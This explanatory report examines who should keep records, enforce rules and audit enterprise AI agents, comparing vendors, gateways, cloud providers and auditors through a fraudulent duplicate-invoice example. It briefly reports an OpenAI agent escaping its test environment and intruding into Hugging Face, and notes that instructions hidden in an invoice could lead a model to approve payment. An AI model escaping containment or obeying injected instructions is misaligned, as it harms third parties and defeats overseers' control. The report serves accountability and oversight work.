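# Who should provide the trust and auditability layer for enterprise AI

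## What a trust and auditability layer does, and who sees what

The trust and auditability layer of a company's AI system, or trust layer for short, is whatever records the system's actions, enforces rules on them and vouches for the result to outsiders. It can be software, a feature of a chip, a firm of accountants, or a combination of these. Companies need one because they seldom build an AI system entirely by themselves. A business typically rents one firm's application, which calls a second firm's model running in a third firm's cloud on a fourth firm's chips. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents on 36 large model developers to identify relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They argue that responsibility fragments when many organisations jointly produce a system, though their data show only which organisations deal with each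 other and do not measure the fragmentation.

AI vendors, cloud and gateway operators, hardware makers and independent auditors each have a case for providing the trust layer. Some proposals divide the layer so that nobody has to rely on a single provider.

### A payment that goes wrong

A company's purchasing department might use an AI agent, a language model that can operate software tools and acts with little supervision. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, matches each one to a purchase order and approves payment. Then it receives a copy of an invoice the company has already paid, with only the bank details changed to a criminal's. The agent approves it, and the company pays the criminal.

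*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses this fault, among others, to test ways of auditing a purchasing agent. The fraud is older than AI agents. *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), from the English chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, describes an Australian construction firm that paid an AU$900,000 invoice in 2024. The invoice came from the supplier's genuine email address, but criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the account details. The firm's bank recovered most of the money. An investigator could ask the firm's accounts team what they had looked at and why they had believed the invoice, but would have only records to examine if an agent had paid it.

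Months later, the company, its insurer and a regulator all want to know what happened. The company hopes one of its suppliers owes it compensation. The insurer wants to know whether the payment checks the company described when it bought the policy were running that day. The regulator asks who allowed software to release funds.

Answering their questions requires much the same evidence. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar scenario in which a bank's mortgage assistant gives a customer unsuitable guidance and the complaint surfaces months later. The bank's reviewers need to know which model version was live, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the deployment, and whether anyone applied an emergency fix. According to the paper, in many current deployments this information is scattered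 across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes an audit trail, a chronological record that links technical events to the people who authorised them and reveals later tampering.

### One request, from invoice to payment

A single invoice passes through a good many hands.

1. The application vendor's software turns the invoice into text and builds a prompt around it. The prompt contains standing instructions, the company's payment rules, the purchase order and a list of tools the model may ask for, such as one that looks up a supplier and one that approves a payment.
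2. The application sends the prompt to a gateway, a service that routes, filters and logs the company's calls to models and tools.
3. The gateway forwards the call to a cloud, which checks the company's account and passes the prompt to a copy of the model. A company that buys directly from the model provider skips this step.
4. The model provider's model works on the prompt. Recent models usually write out private reasoning first and then an answer.
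5. The chips do the arithmetic. If the work runs in a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to read or change, the chip can also sign a statement about the code loaded there. This is hardware attestation.
6. The answer travels back the same way. At this point nobody has paid anything: as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model only emits a structured request, and the customer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation. Here the request names the payment tool, the supplier, the amount and the account number.
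7. The application's code passes the order to the company's payment system, and the bank moves the money. The result returns to the model as fresh text, so one invoice may need several round trips: one to find the order, another to look up the supplier, another to pay.

The mistake could have occurred almost anywhere along this route. The application may have left the earlier payment out of the prompt, or a gateway rule may have covered only large payments. There may also be no single mistake. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can arise from the interaction of several suppliers' components and stay hidden until the customer uses the system. Suppose the application vendor assumed the payment system would reject duplicates, while the company assumed the agent would. Both assumptions would be reasonable, and no supplier's own records would look wrong.

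According to the same analysis, each supplier keeps its knowledge of risks to itself, probably for commercial confidentiality, while the regulated business at the end of the chain remains primarily responsible. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap*, a practitioner's essay, describes the resulting dispute, in which the model company blames the product company's configuration, the product company blames the customer's deployment, and the customer blames undocumented changes by its own implementation team.

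### What each party can see

The table sets out the view from each position. It describes the usual case, and contracts or settings can widen or narrow any entry.

| Party | Prompt | Answer | Tool call | Exact model version | Hidden reasoning | State of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying company | Its own rules and invoices | Yes, through the application | The payment in its own books | The name its vendor reports | A summary at most | Only through an attestation report |
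| Application vendor | Everything it assembles | Yes | Request and execution | Name requested and name reported | A summary at most | Its own servers only |
| Gateway | What passes through it | What passes through it | The request; the execution only if tool traffic also passes through it | Name requested and name reported | A summary at most | Its own servers only |
| Cloud | As it arrives | Yes | Request only | The model it serves | Depends on the hosting arrangement | Yes |
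| Model provider, selling directly | As it arrives, plus its own additions | Yes | Request only | Yes | Yes | The servers it controls |
| Model provider, selling through a cloud | Depends on the cloud's terms | Depends on the cloud's terms | Depends on the cloud's terms | The version it supplied | Depends on the cloud's terms | Depends on the hosting arrangement |
| Chip maker | No | No | No | No | No | Firmware, drivers and configuration, through signed reports |

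No row is complete. An independent auditor has no row because it stands outside the path and sees what the others hand over.

No single organisation sees all of even the most ordinary item, the prompt. Every organisation in the chain can add instructions, and according to *Position is Power* (2025), each can see only its own. The company might keep a perfect copy of its payment rules and never learn that its application vendor had added a line favouring quick approval.

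The tool call divides the evidence differently, between the model provider and the injured party. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) models a provider that logs each call's input, output, time, session and account, but cannot see the agent's tools, its runtime or what it does in the outside world. The injured party sees the action but cannot tell which account was behind it. The paper's example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own evaluation, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. In the invoice case, somebody must match the bank's record of the transfer with the model provider's record of the request.

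*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) tested how much of an agent's decision an investigator can rebuild from the traces that standard tools produce. The study ran one worked example from each of six trace formats through a program that looked for seven kinds of evidence. The action taken was fully recoverable in all six formats, but the model's reasoning was recoverable in none. Evidence of the agent's authorisation appeared in five formats, and evidence of the policy it was acting under appeared in only three. The examples were hand-made and a single person ran the classification, so the pilot cannot rank the vendors. It suggests that a company could prove its agent approved a payment and still be unable to show under which rule.

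Model versions are hard to track because a provider can change the model behind a name. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents a system for auditing agents that addresses this by logging both the identifier the customer requested and the one the provider reported. This is a sensible precaution, but it still relies on the provider to report the second identifier accurately.

Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately withhold their models' raw reasoning from customers. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns it. Customers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on most recent models. They also receive an encrypted copy of the full text to send back in later turns, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it. OpenAI also keeps reasoning text out of its responses and returns opaque or encrypted items. A company can therefore store its agent's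 complete reasoning about the invoice without being able to read it.

The bottom of the stack provides strong but narrow evidence. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes reports that cover a machine's boot process, hardware and firmware configuration. The reports in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* give driver and firmware versions and show whether measurements taken at run time match the reference values. The insurer could use this evidence to establish that a machine was running genuine, unmodified firmware, but not to determine whether the agent should have paid.

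Who can see what also changes over time. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other firms' models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it keeps prompts and outputs for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 models for up to 30 days. AWS staff may review them, and Anthropic does not receive them. For some other models, AWS keeps nothing. An investigator who arrives months later will find no prompt unless the company or one of its suppliers saved a separate copy. The terms also change. According to Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, when the Fable 5 models launched in June 2026, customers could use them on Bedrock only if they agreed to share prompts and outputs with Anthropic. AWS has since replaced that condition with its own review, so an investigator has to establish which terms applied on the day of the payment.

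### Four jobs under one name

People who ask for a trust layer are asking for four different jobs.

Recording is the simplest of these functions. It means capturing the prompt, the answer, the tool call, the versions and the approvals as they occur. Whoever does it needs access to the request as it passes, because a prompt that wasn't saved can't be reconstructed. It also helps if the application can't bypass the recorder.

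Enforcement means applying the company's rules while they can still change the outcome. For example, if a payment is going to a bank account that differs from the one on file, a rule might hold it until an employee has phoned the supplier. The enforcer must sit between the model and the payment system and be able to block the model's requests. Monitoring alone is not enough. Solozobov quotes a criticism that common monitoring tools leave an "observe-but-do-not-act" gap, because they detect a policy breach only after the damage is done.

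Then somebody has to show that the record is intact. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that both the provider and an operator with access to the host machine can rewrite the provider's logs. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, but only if someone other than the record-keeper holds a fingerprint of the original for comparison. This job therefore begins in the data path, where the record originates, and depends on a party outside that path.

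Showing that a record is intact also doesn't show that it is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification firm that fingerprinted 3,413 public web addresses and set aside 82 because it might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the reading stopped exactly at the tool's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Such a fingerprint is authentic but covers only the beginning of the document. Of 298 pages that changed between readings, 294 kept the same length, so checking length alone would have missed nearly every change. Such a check could also miss a swapped bank account number.

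The last job is to give an outside opinion by examining the evidence against stated criteria and signing a conclusion that the insurer and the regulator can use. This opinion is more credible from someone who neither built the system nor gains from a favourable answer. A gateway operator that explains why its own filter passed the invoice is judging its own product, and the application vendor may be a defendant. However, an outsider sees less of the system and must rely on records kept by those who see more.

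A live control enforces rules on each transaction before it takes effect. A periodic audit gives an opinion on whether the controls worked as described, based on weeks or months of past activity and often on a sample. The software industry's usual model is the SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on a service firm's controls, and the Security Boulevard essay calls for similar evidence at every handoff in the AI supply chain. An annual report would not have stopped the duplicate invoice, but an audit could discover that an administrator had switched off the bank-details rule in March, or that the rule had never covered repeat invoices. The live control cannot be relied on to reveal either fault, since whoever can switch it off may also control its log.

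Recording and enforcement are therefore reasons to put the trust layer in the data path, while the need for an outside opinion is a reason to keep it out. The rival proposals for who should provide the layer differ on which of these jobs one party can combine and which need separate parties.

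## The case for AI vendors keeping the record

Anyone investigating the duplicate invoice would probably start with the companies that built the agent, because only they have some of the evidence. The model provider knows which model version answered, which of its safety filters were triggered and what the hidden reasoning contained. Anyone else who records these facts is copying the vendor's report.

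A model provider can also compare traffic across customers, while a deploying company sees only its own. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, argues that the most sophisticated misuse can span many sessions and accounts, and that stolen customer credentials are hard to spot without watching for abnormal traffic. If a criminal tried the same doctored invoice on forty companies' agents, the provider might see a pattern where each company would see only one odd payment.

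Vendors can fix the problems they find. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic's engineers traced weeks of user complaints about worse answers from its Claude models to three infrastructure bugs. One bug sent requests to wrongly configured servers and, in the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to one model. Customers had noticed the symptoms, but only Anthropic could find and fix the cause.

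The last argument is that a vendor's reputation suffers when its product pays criminals. Large customers do have influence. Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention with its Fable 5 model in June 2026, and by September it had worked out an alternative with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs of the largest US banks. But those customers wanted Anthropic to hold less of their data. Commercial pressure makes a vendor attentive to its buyers, who do not include the insurer and the regulator in the invoice case.

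### What vendors hand over now

Anthropic's main offer is the Compliance API, which lets a customer's own software fetch records. Its Activity Feed lists who did what and when, including sign-ins, new chats, file uploads, changed settings and hundreds of other kinds of event. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, events appear within a minute and stay available for six years. The feed starts when the customer switches it on and doesn't include earlier activity. Some administrators can switch it off. The feed records that they did, but almost nothing that happens while it is off can be recovered.

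The Activity Feed contains no prompts or answers, but customers of Claude Enterprise, the subscription for employees who use Anthropic's own applications, can fetch those separately. Chats are kept indefinitely unless the customer's retention policy sets a limit. Transcripts of sessions on employees' computers are kept for six years by default. These transcripts include tool calls and their results, but omit the model's hidden reasoning and the definitions of its tools. They also shorten long tool inputs and results to 10,000 bytes unless the customer asks for more, and replace images and PDFs with placeholders. If an employee had given Claude the fraudulent invoice as a PDF in such a session, the transcript might show only that there had been a document.

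The purchasing agent's activity is recorded in much less detail. The agent calls the model with an API key, as software built on a model usually does, and for that traffic the Compliance API supplies administrative events but no prompts or answers. Even with six years of records, the investigator would learn who created the key but nothing about why the agent approved the payment. Anthropic's older export is even more limited, letting the owners of an Enterprise account download the past 180 days of events, with identifiers in place of chat titles and contents.

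Customers also have trouble proving that they received everything. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* says that the lists come without a total count or a checksum. It advises customers to note where each export began and ended, count the records, and store a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each one. Because the customer makes the hash after the data arrive, it can expose later changes to the customer's copy, but it can't show that Anthropic sent every record or that the records were correct to begin with.

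OpenAI likewise treats employees' use and software's use differently. A December 2025 update to its *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes the Compliance Logs Platform it runs for ChatGPT Enterprise. Customers export log files that each cover a set period and arrive within minutes, and that OpenAI describes as immutable. At the same time, OpenAI added logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and the use of Codex, its coding agent.

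By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to enforce its own usage policies. These logs may contain prompts, answers and the output of safety classifiers. Some features also store content because they need it to work. The Responses interface, one way of calling the models, keeps data for at least 30 days by default, while saved conversations stay until somebody deletes them. Whether an investigator can still find a prompt in the third month therefore depends on which feature the application vendor's programmers chose.

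Salesforce, which sells customer-management software and AI agents, keeps the most detailed record of a single request. According to *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud* (Bhonsle, 2024), the software masks personal information in the prompt and sends the masked prompt to the chosen model. It then scores the answer from 0 to 1 in eight categories, such as toxicity and violence, restores the personal information and shows the result to the user. Salesforce stores the request, the answer, the scores and what the user did next, such as editing the answer or asking for another. If the application changes the model's text, for example by translating it, Salesforce also stores the changed version, so an investigator can tell the model's mistakes from the application's. Salesforce's *Gen Ai Gateway Request DMO* lists the masked prompt among the stored fields, and its *Ai Gateway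 Req Model Diag DMO* lists the model's name, region and error messages.

Customers search these records in their own Salesforce data store. Kira reports in *Salesforce Einstein Trust Layer* that the customer sets the retention period, that Salesforce keeps a further copy for 30 days, and that masking is switched off for agents. Kira writes for eesel AI, a competitor, so a buyer should confirm those details with Salesforce. Under Salesforce's *Einstein Platform Security, Privacy and Architecture* (2026), the customer has 30 days after a contract ends to ask for its exportable data. Salesforce may hold the data in inactive status for up to 120 days and then has another 120 days to overwrite or delete it.

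The same terms rule out the invoice agent. Customers may not submit bank account numbers to these services, except to one text-recognition feature, and a human must make the final decision whenever the AI contributes to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A company that followed the terms would have a good audit trail for its sales emails but would need another provider to record its payments.

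### Privacy at the cost of evidence

Many companies don't want a vendor to keep their prompts at all. Under zero data retention, the vendor stores neither prompts nor answers once it has replied. This protects trade secrets and patients' records, but it also removes the vendor's copy of the evidence. Salesforce customers can give up that copy without negotiating anything because, according to Salesforce's *Trust Layer*, the company has zero-retention agreements with model providers such as OpenAI. Salesforce's log may then be the only record of what passed between Salesforce and the model provider, so nobody can check it against another.

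Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may keep prompts and answers for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child abuse. These exceptions serve the vendor's duty to catch misuse. A fake invoice reads like a real one, so the vendor's filters would probably not flag the agent's approval of it, and no record would remain.

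A court can override a vendor's promise to delete customer data. In May 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT and API output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version, or API customers with zero data retention, whose content OpenAI had never stored. For four months, when a customer covered by the order deleted a chat, OpenAI still had to preserve it. The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025 after the parties reached an agreement, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside. These customers gained no audit trail, because OpenAI held the data separately for the litigation.

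In 2026, vendors disagreed about retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 and their restricted Mythos counterparts, for which prompts and answers are retained for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse shows up only across many requests. OpenAI agreed but chose a different solution. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promised to keep zero retention for its most capable models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the content, or OpenAI stores it encrypted under the customer's keys. Automated systems look for patterns across requests and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer decides whether to share anything more.

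Anthropic has a similar answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no review by Anthropic employees is required. Until the product is available to all eligible customers, Anthropic is offering some customers temporary zero retention on its Fable models.

These designs do much to reconcile privacy with misuse detection. They help the insurer less, because the deploying company takes custody of the content and has its own interest in how events are explained. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* also noted that, before OpenAI published a technical paper, nobody outside the company could check its central claim that the system finds patterns without any employee reading the content. OpenAI's developer documentation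 now refers customers to that paper. Experts can look for flaws in the published design, but they would still need access to the running system to confirm that it matches.

### Whether customers can check a vendor's word

The main objection to vendor-kept records is that a vendor could misreport facts only it knows without anyone noticing. Researchers have tested this with vendors' claims about which model answered and how much hidden reasoning it did, both of which customers pay for.

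A provider could save money by serving a smaller or compressed model under the advertised name. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used a statistical test to judge whether answers from an API and answers from a trusted copy of the same model came from the same source. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected the typical alteration 77% of the time. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published version. Customers of those 11 services were not getting quite the model advertised, though this doesn't prove deceit, since compression or a software error can also cause a mismatch.

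That method needs a trusted copy for comparison. Anyone can download Llama, but nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has a reference copy of their closed models. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined the tests that remain possible and tried to evade each one as a dishonest provider might. Tests based on text alone had difficulty detecting lightly compressed models and providers that swapped the model for only some requests. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each word worked better, but many providers don't reveal them. The paper suggests hardware attestation as a sounder remedy.

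Hidden reasoning is harder to check, because customers pay for each token (a word or piece of a word) without seeing the text. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to audit it. The provider makes a numerical fingerprint of every hidden token and combines the fingerprints into a hash tree, a structure whose single top value changes if any fingerprint does. An auditor then requests a few fingerprints, checks that they belong to the tree, and tests whether they relate to the question and the answer, which would expose padding. The method caught inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. It could also prevent a provider from substituting a more flattering version of its reasoning during a lawsuit, because the provider would have committed to the original at the time. But the method works only if the provider agrees to take part.

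Vendors have several replies to their critics. On substitution, Anthropic wrote in its 2025 postmortem that it never lowers model quality because of demand or server load. The bugs it described are evidence of the company's good faith, but they also support the critics' point, because customers had to wait for Anthropic to tell them what had gone wrong. On hidden reasoning, OpenAI said in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) that it made its decision after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and its own ability to monitor the model's thoughts. Competitive advantage is a commercial reason and does not help an investigator.

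Vendors also point to checks on themselves. Salesforce commissions SOC 2 reports and holds a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Both cover its general controls, and neither could establish what happened to a particular invoice. Anthropic describes a tamper-proof log of every time its reviewers open retained data, and its Activity Feed can show customers that Anthropic acted on their accounts. The entry doesn't identify the employee, because the email field for such events is always empty, according to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*. These measures address snooping, which is what most customers worry about, but they don't test whether the recorded model version was the one actually used.

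The most useful concession vendors can make is to let customers copy the record as events happen. Anthropic's *Compliance API* says the company's agents for programming and office work, Claude Code and Cowork, can stream records, including prompts and answers, to a system the customer runs. The customer can then compare its copy with Anthropic's and catch later edits to either. But both copies come from Anthropic's software, so any entry that was false from the start would appear in both.

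### Where each record stops

Even an honest vendor records only its own product. Anthropic's transcripts leave out Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, and anything on an employee's computer that never reaches Anthropic's servers. When an OpenAI model calls a tool on another company's server, that company's retention rules apply to the data the model sends. Salesforce's AI services run on its other products and Amazon's infrastructure, each with separate documentation.

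Anthropic suggests matching its events to a company's other security logs by user, email address, network address and time. This works reasonably well for employees, but an agent has no email address. Anthropic identifies an agent's activity by the API key, which may belong to the application vendor and serve many customers at once. The company has to match requests to payments itself unless it routes every call through one place.

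## The case for one intermediary in the data path

If every call to a model or a tool passes through one gateway, the gateway can record the model's request and the resulting payment under the same reference number, whichever vendor built the agent. It can also refuse the payment.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell gateways as part of their clouds. Kong, LiteLLM, Portkey and Cloudflare offer gateways that connect to many providers' models. The two groups give much the same reasons for having a gateway but disagree about who should run it.

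### A model call through a gateway

When the purchasing agent needs a model to read an invoice, the application sends its prompt to the gateway instead of to the model provider.

The gateway first identifies the caller. Microsoft's *Configure AI Gateway in API Management for Azure AI Foundry* describes a gateway that removes any key the caller has attached and uses its own identity for the onward request. The application then needs no key to the model, so programmers have less opportunity to bypass the gateway. Because the model provider sees every request as coming from the gateway, only the gateway's log connects a particular request to the purchasing agent.

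Next the gateway checks whether this agent may use this model and has any budget left. Amazon's Bedrock Gateway, in preview for selected customers, lets a company set a dollar limit for each user, group or role. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), requests over the limit stop before they reach a model, and AWS's activity log records every change to the limit.

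The gateway may then redact the prompt. Kong advertises masking for more than 20 categories of personal data in 12 languages. In the invoice case, redaction could hide the fraud, because the fraudulent invoice differs from the genuine one only in its bank details. If the gateway replaced every account number with the same placeholder, the model could not detect the difference. A separate placeholder for each number would preserve it.

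The gateway can then choose a model by price, speed or the subject of the request. Some gateways can also skip the model by using a semantic cache, which stores earlier answers and reuses one when a new request means nearly the same thing. This saves money on repeated questions, but if the company sets the matching too loosely, the cache could treat a duplicate invoice as a repeated question and return the approval it stored for the original.

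The gateway converts the prompt into the format the chosen provider expects and forwards it. Microsoft offers a preview feature that handles this conversion behind a single address, so a company can write a policy once and apply it to every provider's models.

When the answer comes back, the gateway inspects it for leaked data or forbidden content and writes a log entry. A typical entry gives the caller, the model, the number of tokens, the cost and the time taken. The settings determine whether it also includes the text of the prompt and answer. Without the text, an investigator could tell that the agent called a model at 10:42 but not which invoice it was reading.

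If the provider fails to respond, the gateway can send the request to another provider's model. This keeps the invoices moving but makes the outcome less certain. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), an analyst firm's assessment of 23 governance products, points out that substituting a model can change the quality of the answers, the price, the region and the company's contractual exposure. The log therefore has to include both the failed and the successful attempts, or the investigator may question the wrong provider.

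These steps take time, and the published measurements give little idea of how much. Kong's *Considering AI Gateway alternatives?* claims 859% higher throughput and 86% lower latency than LiteLLM, and 228% higher throughput and 65% lower latency than Portkey. But Kong is comparing its own product with its competitors', and the percentages don't show how many milliseconds a gateway adds to a call. Much of the delay will depend on which checks the company switches on. Comparing a number with a limit is almost instant, but a check that sends the prompt to a second model has to wait for that model to finish. A company that needs a reliable figure would need to time its own traffic with its own checks running.

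### A tool call through a gateway

The model's answer may be a request to pay the supplier. Amazon has a separate gateway for such requests in AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains how the gateway works.

1. The agent's code sends the request to the gateway, which stops it before it reaches the payment tool.
2. The gateway passes the request to a policy engine. The engine compares the company's rules with the identity of the caller, the tool, the resource and the inputs, such as the amount.
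3. The engine allows or denies the call, and AWS logs the decision.
4. If the engine allows the call, the gateway forwards it to the tool and returns the result to the agent.

Programmers can add their own code to run before or after the tool, as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors* (2026) describes. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes how a rule can also use a content filter, which rates a request from 0 to 1. The rule compares the rating with a threshold, with no change to the agent's code.

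Keeping the rules outside the agent improves security. An instruction hidden in an invoice might cause the model to approve a payment, but the policy engine doesn't follow instructions in the invoice. The engine still depends on someone having written the right rule. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a company that wants only one employee to process refunds, with a limit of "$500 or less". The sample code permits only amounts below 500, so it would reject a refund of exactly $500 that the written requirement allows. The error is trivial here, but an auditor who read only the English version would misdescribe what the gateway enforces.

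Some rules can depend on earlier events. AgentCore can require an approval before a transfer, block an action after a set number of attempts, or keep a running total under a budget. A company could hold any payment to a new account until an employee had confirmed the change. However, these rules can use only events from the current session. The duplicate invoice might arrive weeks after the original, so the company would need custom code to search its payment records for a match.

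Amazon is also trying to reduce mistakes in the rules themselves. Its Greenlight service, previewed on 1 December 2026, turns written instructions into fixed rules and uses mathematical logic to verify that agents stay within them. AWS says companies will have to test each rule only once, because a proof covers every situation (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). KBY Technologies sensibly objects that enforcing a rule strictly doesn't make it the right rule. For example, a proof that no agent can pay more than $10,000 without approval doesn't prevent an agent from paying a false invoice for $9,000.

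### The shared argument for a single path

Both camps say a company should write its rules in one place. AWS says teams can set boundaries once and apply them across all their agents and tools. Palo Alto Networks (2026), the security company that bought Portkey in May, describes a gateway as the "central nervous system for all AI traffic". These are sales claims, but keeping rules in one place does save work. A company with a dozen AI applications would otherwise have to enter its bank-details rule in a dozen settings screens, then find and update each one when the rule changed.

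They also argue that evidence from one gateway comes in one format. This matters most for records of the rules, which were often missing from agents' traces in Solozobov's pilot. A gateway that decides whether to allow a payment can store the rule it applied next to the payment. If the company also recorded who approved the rule, it could then answer the regulator's question about who let software release funds.

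Finally, a gateway observes every call, while a yearly audit usually examines a sample. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional compliance work depends on people taking screenshots of settings and assembling them for an auditor. According to the paper, this typically takes more than a hundred hours per audit, and a change to the system can make the evidence inaccurate before anyone submits it. The paper proposes software that continuously collects evidence from monitoring tools and uses brief, read-only access to check settings without taking in prompts or source code. One author lists a compliance product's address as his contact, so the paper has a commercial interest behind it.

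Their design reads other tools' records from outside the data path, so it can't block a payment. But it does support the gateway operators' point about timing. A check of the settings in December might miss that an administrator switched off a rule in March and restored it in April, but the gateway's daily records should reveal the gap, unless the same administrator controls them.

Microsoft makes the same case more broadly. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026) describes an architecture with four functions, which Microsoft calls policy, control, visibility and proof. The architecture ties written policies to enforcement while an application runs, and to evidence for auditors. The controls and the proof both come from the same supplier's products.

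### The clouds' version

Cloud providers argue that they already run most of what a trust layer needs. A company's staff sign in through the provider's identity system, its administrators set permissions there, and the provider bills for computing and logs activity. The company can then add an agent as another user with its own identity and restricted access. AWS, as quoted by KBY Technologies, says each agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for".

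Microsoft has gone furthest in trying to manage its rivals' agents. In May it launched Agent 365, which lets administrators observe and control agents in one place, at $15 per user per month (Microsoft, 2026). By November, organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it, according to Microsoft (2026). Administrators can import lists of agents from Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and other platforms. Microsoft is giving those agents identities in Entra, its sign-in system, so that administrators can revoke their access. On some platforms Agent 365 also receives the prompts given to an agent, its actions and its tool calls. Microsoft labels the wider identity feature a preview and warns that capabilities vary by platform.

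Microsoft receives much of this information second-hand. If the purchasing agent runs on Salesforce, Agent 365 can display Salesforce's account of what happened, but it did not monitor the request directly. That account is useful for finding an agent and its owner, but it adds little as independent evidence.

Microsoft's actual gateway is a different product that began as a set of features in Azure API Management, a service for controlling software interfaces. InfoQ's *Azure API Management Ships Unified Model API and MCP Content Safety* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Microsoft extended it to models from Anthropic and Google and added safety checks on tool calls and on messages between agents. InfoQ's *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service* (2026) reports that companies can now buy the gateway separately. The first 10,000 requests a month are free, and Microsoft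 will begin charging for use beyond that on 1 January 2027.

Amazon's tools deal more with what an agent may do. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that the tool-call rules were available in thirteen regions. In December, AWS previewed individual identities for agents and the subagents they create, along with the spending limits and Greenlight. In *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, Hinchcliffe (2026) interprets these launches as an attempt to govern companies' automated work even when another firm's model performs it. AWS launched its own model, Ergo, at the same event, so it now offers to supervise models that compete with one it sells.

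Google places its gateway at the entrance and exit of its agent platform. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* explains that the gateway can govern calls from users to agents and calls from agents to tools anywhere on the internet. Each agent has a trackable identity, and a registry lists the agents and tools a company has approved. By default, the gateway blocks remote tools that are not in the registry. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* also describes an audit trail of data access, requests and responses.

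The same overview lists important limits. The agents have to run on one of two Google services, and for one of these the gateway covers only outgoing calls. The gateway accepts all ordinary web traffic, but it can read the details only of requests that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A bank's payment service may well use an ordinary web interface instead. The gateway could then control whether the agent reached the bank, but could not itself apply a rule about the amount.

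A company can also set these controls to log without enforcing. Google's access checks have a trial mode that only records what they would have done. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway* describes a similar choice for its content filter, which can either block and redact or only log violations. The insurer in the invoice case would need to know which mode was active on the day, because a log of correctly identified violations might come from a company that blocked none of them.

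### The independents' version

Companies rarely use just one cloud. A sales department might run agents on Salesforce while programmers build others on Amazon and the finance team buys a product that uses Google's models. Independent gateway firms argue that no cloud provider will support all of these systems equally well, because each has reasons to steer customers towards its own services. They say only a firm that sells no model can apply the same rules to every model.

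Kong's comparison argues that Amazon's Bedrock delivers every model through AWS services, which makes it hard to move a working setup elsewhere. It says that Google's product makes customers partly dependent on Google, and that Microsoft's is designed for Azure first. It adds that in many Azure deployments, requests to models from companies other than OpenAI get limited supervision. Kong offers its own gateway as the remedy, and says it works with thousands of models and can run in any cloud or in a customer's own data centre.

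Kong has its own interest in the comparison, and it is just as critical of the other independents. It says that LiteLLM's main safety filters are still in beta and that Portkey lacks central control over tool servers. Its criticism of Microsoft is at least partly out of date, since Microsoft's gateway now covers Anthropic's and Google's models and checks tool calls. A buyer should treat Kong's page as a list of things to test.

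The strict neutrality claim, that only a firm with no model to sell *can* cover all models, is hard to defend. All three clouds now offer some control over work that involves other firms' models or tools. Amazon's rules also use Cedar, a permissions language that AWS developed, released as open source and placed with an industry foundation. This reduces one kind of dependence, because a company could in principle take its Cedar rules to another supplier, though it would need to rewrite the names of tools and users in them.

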